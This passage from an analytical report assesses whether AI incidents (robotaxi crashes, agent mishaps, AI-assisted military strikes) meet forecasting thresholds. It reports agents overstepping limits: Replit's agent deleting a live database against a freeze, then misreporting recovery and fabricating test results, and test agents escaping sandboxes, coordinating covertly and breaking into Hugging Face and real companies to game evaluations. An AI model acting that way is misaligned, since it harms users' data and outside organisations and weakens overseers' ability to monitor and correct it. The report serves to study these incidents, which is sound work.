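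The robotics researcher Missy Cummings wants to know how often remote staff help the cars. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance met industry standards, but the automotive journalist Junko Yoshida says the number of staff per car is still unknown. The extent of this help matters for judging how well the AI drives alone, but it matters less for passengers, who get the AI and the remote staff together.

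Zipper also warns that road deaths might not fall even if robotaxis are safer, because people may travel more when rides are pleasant. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel the benefit.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

The gap between the 58 serious-injury crashes expected and the 3 observed is too wide to put down to chance, even though such crashes are rare. If Waymo had overestimated the human rate fivefold, the expected number would be about 12, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have only a 0.3% chance of three or fewer.

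Deaths are much harder to compare. US drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so they would kill an average of 2.4 over 200 million miles. If deaths happen independently, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 9% chance (e^(−2.4)) of driving that far without killing anyone. The last column in the table assumes that human drivers on Waymo's city streets are half as deadly as the national average.

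| Driverless miles | Deaths expected at the national rate | Chance of none | Chance of none at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 1.5 | 22% | 47% |
| 200 million | 2.4 | 9% | 30% |
| 271 million | 3.3 | 4% | 20% |

Waymo's cars are not known to have caused a death in their 271 million miles. That is fairly good evidence that they are safer than the average American driver, but weak evidence that they are safer than people driving on the same streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would require about 2 billion miles.

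Matthew Raifman, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used similar data to make Waymo look worse than human drivers. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million miles, while American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death.

This comparison is unfair to Waymo. If two cars each drive 40 million miles and then collide, killing one person, the national statistics record one death in 80 million miles, but each car has been in a fatal crash after only 40 million. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, according to Waymo. If fatal crashes involve more than about 1.3 on average, Raifman's comparison favours Waymo once this is corrected. The number of deaths is also very small. Even at one death per 80 million miles, there is a 47% chance of two or more deaths in 127 million miles. Raifman agrees that Waymo has not driven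 far enough for clear conclusions.

### One fault in every car

Unlike human drivers, who make mistakes separately, all the cars in a fleet may run the same faulty software. Such shared faults have already affected fleets several times, though without mass casualties. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

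Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests that faults in shared software are not always easy to repair. Its cars drove past stopped buses with flashing red lights, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo said it had corrected the software in every car by November 17, 2025, and issued a formal recall in December. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

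Some harm from a fleet failure would not appear in crash statistics. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026) describes a car that briefly delayed ambulances during a mass shooting. If the delay had caused a patient's death, that death would not have involved a crash.

At its present size, Waymo's fleet is very unlikely to kill 100 people in one failure. Its published totals for March and June 2026 imply that it drives about 560,000 driverless miles a day. At the death rate for human drivers, driving that far every day would result in about one death every 150 days. To kill 100 people in a day, a bad update would have to make the cars about 15,000 times as deadly as human drivers.

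The danger grows with the size of the fleet. If Waymo's fleet were 100 times larger, an update that made the cars 50 times as deadly would kill about 100 people in three days. Waymo might well stop its cars sooner, since a sudden series of deaths would be hard to miss. A deliberate attack that made cars crash at the same moment would leave no time to react, but it would not count under the malfunction rule because a person would have directed it.

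### Totals over years and single-event thresholds

Unrelated crashes spread over years cannot meet a threshold for deaths in a single event, but a failure across a fleet could. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* requires 500 deaths. It combines connected incidents only if the same AI system causes them within 24 hours, while Carlini's limit is three days.

If a disaster is defined by a running total of deaths, driverless cars could eventually reach the threshold, though not soon. At the human rate, 100 deaths would take about 8.3 billion miles, some 30 times as far as Waymo has driven. Safer cars would take longer, but they would still pass the threshold quickly if everyone used them. If automated cars did all US driving and were five times safer than people, they would kill about 8,000 people a year, which would count as a disaster by this definition even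 though they would prevent some 32,000 deaths a year.

### How the forecasts did

It is unclear how Manifold's creator resolved the 2025 item on a deadly crash with no driver present. Under its written terms, the item should have resolved No unless a qualifying crash happened outside the United States. Human driving caused both US deaths that year in crashes involving a driverless car, and the creator had excluded deaths with that cause.

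| Manifold question | Probability | Likely outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly crash in 2025, no driver present | 60% (April 2025) | No | 0.36 |
| The same | 54% (May 2025) | No | 0.29 |
| Deadly crash in 2025, driver present | 77% (May 2025) | Unclear | 0.05 if Yes, 0.59 if No |
| Fatal crash involving a Waymo before July 2026 | 13% (May 2026) | No | 0.02 |

On the item with no driver present, traders did slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50%. Their forecast was still defensible. Waymo drove roughly 120 million driverless miles in 2025, and human drivers would kill about 1.4 people over that distance. The traders' 54% chance of at least one death would be about right if driverless cars were half as deadly as human drivers. If they caused 95% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, the reduction Waymo reports for serious crashes in general,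 the right forecast would have been about 7%.

The low score for the 13% forecast depends on a generous reading of the question. Manifold's *Will a Waymo self-driving car be involved in a fatal accident* covers any fatal crash before July 1, 2026, regardless of fault, and its criteria set no starting date. Under a literal reading, the 2025 crashes had already made the answer Yes, which would raise the score to 0.76. The traders evidently meant a new crash, and the one in Dallas came five weeks after the deadline.

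Thrun's hope of far fewer crashes looks justified for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets. But driverless cars account for a tiny share of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year, so they can hardly have affected the national death toll yet. The warnings about shared software were right that one fault can appear across a fleet and that a correction sent to every car may not work. The mass deaths that Koopman feared have not happened.

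## Mishaps of coding and computer-use agents

A coding agent writes and runs programs, and a computer-use agent operates websites and applications as a person would. Both can accidentally delete files or change settings on systems that people depend on.

A typical mishap starts with an ordinary instruction to an agent that has permission to do more than the task requires. The agent takes a wrong step, no person or program checks it in time, and someone loses data or money.

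### How Replit's agent deleted a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he had worked with the agent for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, meaning to change nothing. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it.

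The agent could still change the live database, so the freeze worked only if the agent followed instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that it ran several commands without asking for approval and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A confirmation step that the agent could not skip would probably have prevented this.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Replit recovered the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a way to restore an earlier version of the database. AI Incident Database's *Replit* also lists fabricated test results and fake data. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not it is true.

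The deletion counts under the malfunction and contribution rules. It probably counts under the primary-cause rule too, since Lemkin had forbidden any changes, though Replit may share the blame for giving the agent so much access. The lasting loss was far too small to match any of the forecasts.

Bad advice from an agent can also do harm. In 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's question on a company forum, and the agent posted a reply of its own. The advice was wrong, and as a result employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, according to Bonifield (2026). Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

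In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, documented 44 incidents in which agents used inside AI companies acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied the information. Some agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026 and involved AI agents or similar systems. It separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations of what could go wrong.

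| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures with no attacker are the closest match to the malfunction rule, but fewer than half resemble the Replit case. The AI itself acted in 82 of them, and 44 of those involved physical systems without generative AI (AI that produces text or code). The other 38 were failures by agents like Replit's, and 34 of them did real harm.

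The registry is weak evidence that autonomy itself increases harm. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for simple assistants. But most of the assistant records describe security flaws that researchers reported before anyone was harmed. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the whole registry the same mix of record types, the figures were 45% and 42%.

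The registry cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agent tasks went well. It also cannot show how large the losses were, because too few sources gave a figure. Each event counts as one record, however many people it affected. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

They also found a gap in how developers test agents. Every test in one widely used set of 1,054 includes an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to find, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database when no attacker is involved.

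### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In most of these tests, a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a practice computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Testers usually switch off the safeguards in customers' versions to find out the most the model can do.

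OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case, which involved the company's own agents. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but on May 12 one of them left a note for the others in a shared software store. Agents later turned the store into a message board and found a way through it to the internet. They searched for answers to their test tasks, and between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

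The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the flag, but they had read that the public version of the test also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the days they spent breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

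Agents responded differently to the message board. Some refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another noted that it should not harm real systems, then carried on after a different agent posted "GO".

OpenAI first called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026), then in August called it a "warning shot". It accepted that the models' actions were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with what the developers wanted. It admitted that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May. Its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

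In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also concluded that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, so their conclusions do not rest only on the company's public account.

Another OpenAI agent had entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. It opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal this (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI later told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

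### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and in August the company found a fourth in records that its first search had missed. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude could attack.

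| Model | What it did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | No more severe than the others, on a first assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library | 15 real systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database |
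| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Stopped after concluding that the company was real |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It revised that judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, blaming two faults in the models as well as the configuration error. The faults were biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its target was real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

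Experiments on Mythos 5 led to much of this change. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. If the only problem had been an honest mistake, better evidence should have changed its behaviour sooner.

The internal research model continued the attack in most reruns, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

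Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its task or had tried to hide what it did. METR is also investigating the four cases.

### Google, Meta and the British tests

Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May 2026 after the testing firm Irregular connected the models to the internet by mistake. According to press reports collected by Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, the model stopped in each case after determining that the company was real. Gemini reportedly took no data (Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google had known about the break-ins since July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google argued that they did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm.

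In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems after a similar error by Irregular. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) adds that the model changed them, though the entry is an AI-written summary of news reports. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta compared the case to those at other companies and promised a full account.

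The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and, over 122 test attempts, found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action online. In the most serious, Mythos 5 used false identities to try to persuade real programmers to accept malicious code. The institute said these efforts failed and that it knew of no resulting harm.

### Whether the break-ins count as AI harm

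Companies or governments have confirmed at least 11 cases in which an agent entered a real outside system without permission. Four involved Anthropic, three Google, three OpenAI and one Meta. In one of the OpenAI cases, a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Nine of the 11 cases happened in tests that Irregular built or ran.

All 11 cases meet the contribution rule. The malfunction rule is harder to apply to the test cases because people had told the models to attack something. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objected that the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three companies Claude broke into would not have happened without prompting. That is true, but the prompts concerned fictional targets or test problems, and nobody asked the models to attack a real company.

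The objection is weakest for the Hugging Face case. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that configuration errors put Anthropic's and Meta's models online, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out. The Hugging Face case therefore also best fits the primary-cause rule, since the people who left internet access open share the blame in the nine Irregular cases. But it might still fail Metaculus's version of the malfunction rule, because OpenAI had monitored its agents poorly and missed warnings for weeks.

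### How the forecasts compare

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, report before 2025 of an AI independently gaining unauthorised access | 5% (December 2024) | No | 0.0025 |
| Manifold, serious incident from a misaligned agent in 2025 | 47% (May 2025) | Probably No | 0.22 |
| Manifold, cybersecurity incident from a misaligned agent in 2025 | 46% (May 2025) | Probably No | 0.21 |
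| Manifold, loss of control costing over $100 million in 2026 | 25% (May 2026) | Open, no qualifying event known | 0.06 if No |

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was open for a single day, about three weeks before its deadline, and its 29 forecasters put the chance at 5%. At a constant rate, that means about a 56% chance within a year. The first confirmed break-ins at outside organisations became public about 19 months after the forecast, and at the same rate there was a 27% chance of waiting at least that long. The forecasters therefore look somewhat too worried, if anything, though some of the 5% may have reflected doubt about whether an earlier report already qualified.

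On the known evidence, the two items about misaligned agents in the 2025 list on Manifold should both have resolved No, though it is unclear how the list's creator resolved them. The deliberately strict criteria required someone to demonstrate that an AI had acted "maliciously and intentionally" in pursuit of goals its users and developers had not intended. The Replit deletion meets the list's definition of a cybersecurity incident, because it destroyed important data in a live system, but nobody has shown malice. A serious incident also required a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage.

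The Hugging Face break-in happened just over six months too late to be on the list. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access for the group, which nobody had intended. This case would have been harder to classify, because whether the behavior was malicious depends on what "malicious" means for an AI.

The 2026 question on Manifold does not require malice. The Hugging Face break-in fits the question's definition of loss of control, since the agents acted in ways their developers had not intended and evaded oversight. But the damage falls short of the $100 million threshold, because no one has published an estimate anywhere near that amount.

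OpenAI's own costs could complicate that answer. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" after it paused training, and a long delay to a large training run could be very expensive. But OpenAI chose the pause as a precaution, so a trader who counted these costs as damage would have to argue that the agents had directly caused them.

The question also requires public documentation by December 31, 2026. The public learned of the Medicare and Google cases three or four months after they happened, and of Anthropic's first case after about eight months. A large loss in the autumn of 2026 might therefore not be public when the question closes.

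State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes two more extreme events. In one, an AI-led cyberattack steals a leading lab's complete model. In the other, a deployed agent copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after its original is shut down. Neither prediction specifies a probability or a minimum amount of damage. The second covers only deployed agents, so an agent that escaped from a test might not count. Of the 69 predictions the report has graded since 2018, 48% came true in full, but most were about business and research, so that rate is a poor guide to rare accidents.

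Forecasters correctly predicted the kinds of incident that agents would cause. By September 2026, agents had deleted data against instructions, escaped from isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. None of the confirmed cases reached the scale of the more damaging events that had been forecast.

### Near misses or contained damage

Many people who examined the Hugging Face case regard it as a near miss. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards before "a more consequential incident" and warned that a more capable model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems.

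The best argument for this view is that the agents could have done much more damage with their access. They had full control of at least one Hugging Face server and used it to look for test answers, but with a different task they might have been able to destroy data. Detection was also poor in several cases. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had noticed the break-in, and OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on and off for about two months.

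Others see these incidents as failures of containment that ordinary security can correct. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, the public library's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious software after about an hour, and Replit could restore its customer's data.

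The tests also lacked safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic reported that the protections on one of its released models would have blocked the three cases it studied closely. But one Anthropic monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. All of these results come from the companies' own tests.

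The small losses so far are good evidence that most break-ins by agents do not cause a disaster, but much weaker evidence about whether a small share of them would. If one break-in in four caused $100 million in damage, there would be only a 4% chance that none of the 11 did. If one in ten did, the chance would be 31%. These figures assume that the cases are independent, but nine involved the same testing firm, so the 11 provide less evidence than independent cases would.

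Correcting Irregular's set-up should prevent many repeats, which supports the more optimistic view. But agents are becoming more capable and more common, and a small risk per break-in adds up. If each break-in had a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage, the chance of at least one in another 11 doing so would be about 10%.

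## Deaths from AI-assisted military targeting

The agents' break-ins killed nobody, but armed forces use AI to help with targeting, and two strikes in which AI reportedly played a part each killed more than 100 people. Both death tolls exceed the lowest thresholds in the forecasts, so whether the strikes count depends on the attribution rule.

### How AI enters a strike

Armies collect far more data than their analysts can look at. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The US military relies on the AI in Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, to flag objects such as vehicles. Analysts then check the labels.

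Maven also combines these images with radar signals and electronic communications. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it can identify the unit best placed to attack a target and propose munitions. A person then approves or rejects the strike. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that the software can do the remaining work of connecting the approved target to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave approval on a phone or tablet.

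Maven is a decision-support system, which recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further approval. The head of Palantir's UK business told reporters that there is "always a human in the loop", according to MyJoyOnline.

That assurance means little unless the human reviewer reads the underlying intelligence and sometimes refuses a strike. The software in effect chooses the target if the reviewer sees only a name and approves nearly everything.

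Even a careful reviewer depends on what the software detects. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that all three were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had apparently detected the vehicle correctly, and people then judged it to be a threat.

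### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military has reportedly used at least three such systems in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings to bomb, and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Lavender identifies people. According to The Conversation, a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to their family.

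Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation whose sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. According to Longreads (2024), one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the target was male.

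If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Reviewing each name for an hour would have taken one person about 18 years of full-time work. Checking that a target was male would have missed most errors, because a man with no link to Hamas would pass.

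The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military and the six officers who spoke to +972 Magazine (2024) agreed that software compiled information about people and that officers approved the strikes, but disagreed about how much those officers checked. One of the six said the army treated the results "as if it were a human decision". Outsiders cannot settle this because the sources were anonymous, but six officers' accounts are better evidence than one.

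In April 2025 The New York Times reported that Israeli officers searching for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in October 2023 had used an AI tool to analyse his phone calls and estimate where he was. Israel then bombed that part of Jabaliya, killing Biari and more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths. As far as the report shows, the AI worked as its users hoped, and they chose to bomb a crowded area.

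Nobody has published a count of the people killed in strikes based on Lavender's list, but the number could easily exceed 1,000. Gaza's health ministry recorded about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war, the period when, according to the officers, the army relied on Lavender most. If one in 15 of those deaths came from strikes on people Lavender had marked, the total would be 1,000.

### The school in Minab

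On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had earlier reported at least 175 deaths. The attackers used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets on February 28.

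As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the strike. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that, according to preliminary findings, outdated targeting data was to blame, and that officials considered AI an unlikely cause. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share data.

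*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the fullest case that people were at fault. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a US target list for a long time. People compile that list, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

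Maven may still have passed the mistake on. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, describes an analysis in which the system adopted the wrong classification and nobody verified it. O'Connor also mentions press reports of over-reliance on AI. These accounts are consistent with Albergotti's if people entered the bad data and the software carried it through to the strike.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the US had carried out the strike and that it amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). US officials, the people who know what Maven displayed that day, did not respond to the mission's requests for information.

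The incident databases have described the AI's role less cautiously than the investigators have. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, states as fact that algorithmic recommendations contributed to the attack. The entry in AI Incident Database's *Palantir* qualifies the AI's role with "reportedly" and "purportedly".

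### Drones that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons would fit the malfunction rule better, but there is little evidence of deaths from them. In October 2023, New Scientist reported a claim by the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Saker that its drones had found and attacked Russian targets without a human operator, on a small scale. Saker had a commercial interest in the claim and did not identify anyone killed.

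Many other drones in Ukraine use AI only for the last part of the flight. A human operator picks the target, and the drone keeps following it if jamming cuts the radio link.

Ukrainian manufacturers also have practical reasons to keep a person involved. The developer Aero Center said automatic targeting would miss more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) left the final decision to strike to a human.

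Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, according to Pentagon figures that Air Force Times took from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The Brennan Center applies the 60% figure only to recognising a tank in good weather. The system may have improved since. Better recognition alone would not have saved the school in Minab, because the error was about what a building was used for.

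If an autonomous drone misidentified a bus as a military truck and struck it, the deaths would count under the malfunction rule. But small drones carry small warheads, so killing 100 people in a single event would probably require the same fault in many drones at once.

### The same strikes under the three rules

| Strikes | Deaths | Malfunction rule | Primary-cause rule | Contribution rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
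| Jabaliya, October 2023 | More than 125 civilians | Does not count | Does not count | Counts, if the press account is right |
| People on Lavender's list, from October 2023 | Unknown, possibly over 1,000 | Does not count | Disputed | Counts, if the officers' account is right |
| Minab, February 2026 | 156 or more | Does not count | Does not count, on the known evidence | Counts on a loose version, unproven on a strict one |

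None of these deaths clearly counts under the malfunction rule. Lavender's mistakes come closest, but if the army knew and accepted the error rate, the errors were expected.

The primary-cause rule is hardest to apply to Lavender. If the officers' account is accurate, the software largely determined who was on the list, and 20 seconds of review hardly changed that. But people chose to bomb homes and set the number of civilians it was acceptable to kill. The officers told +972 Magazine that this limit was 15 to 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks. Carlini's wording suggests that the humans were the primary cause, because the officers, like the engineer in Carlini's bridge example, approved the AI's work knowing it could be wrong. On a more practical reading, the primary cause is whatever selected the victim, and some of the deaths could count.

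In the Minab case, however, poor human review would not make the AI the source of the mistake, because the best available evidence is that people had put the target on the list. If nobody reviewed it that week, the humans involved were more negligent.

Under a strict contribution rule, a strike counts only if it would not have happened without the AI. The Jabaliya strike may count, because Israeli intelligence had reportedly been unable to locate Biari. The Minab strike probably does not, if the compound was already a planned target. The best counter-argument is that without the AI's speed there would have been fewer targets on the first day, and someone might have had time to notice the new walls. That is plausible, but a large army could review 1,000 targets properly. At one hour per target, 42 reviewers on duty around the clock, working in shifts, could do it in a day. The Pentagon has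 not disclosed how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

The loosest version of the rule would cover nearly the whole air campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If one person died for every 13 strikes, the total would exceed 1,000 deaths, but most of those strikes might have happened even if planners had used older software.

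### For and against counting these deaths

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, gives the main reason to count these deaths. He told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence, so mistakes will follow, and that a flaw in the software's design can have outsized effects. Human approval then becomes a weak safeguard while the number of strikes is rising.

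Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a related argument about institutions. It accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence behind the Minab strike. Its greater concern is that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers use their judgment, which it says makes it a mistake to look for a single moment when the AI erred.

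Figures from Somalia are consistent with a link between AI and civilian deaths, but do not prove one. The US began using Maven there in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before that with the two years after, as Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
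| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths slightly more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, which could explain both changes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm there, which counts against a common claim by supporters of the technology.

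Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, instead blames the Pentagon for the Minab strike. Crootof (2026) compares it with two earlier US mistakes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, with no AI involved. Armed forces made such errors long before they had Maven, so the size of the Minab death toll is not evidence that AI caused the deaths.

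Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, takes a position between the two. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it only copies what people already do. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

The law of war supports Crootof's position on blame. It requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who approves a computer-generated target list without reading it has breached those duties and cannot pass them to the computer. A forecaster can accept this account of who is answerable and still count the deaths when assessing whether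 AI is making war deadlier for civilians.

### Which forecasts would change

Forecasting questions have mostly excluded AI-assisted strikes. Manifold Markets' *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* excludes war deaths in which AI "serves merely as a tool or assistant". Manifold's billion-dollar question counts a strike by AI-led hardware only if it was "unintended by its operators" and would not have happened under manual control.

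The Minab strike would probably fail both parts of that test. The operators meant to hit the building, though they presumably didn't mean to hit a school, and they could have fired the same missile at the same place without Maven.

The table shows what would happen to five forecasts under a loose contribution rule instead of their own. It covers only Minab, because the Gaza strikes of 2023 happened before most of these forecasts.

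| Forecast | Minab under the present wording | Under a loose contribution rule |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 100 deaths or $1 billion by the end of 2031 | No | Yes |
| Manifold, 100 deaths or $1 billion, by year | Probably No | Yes, in 2026 |
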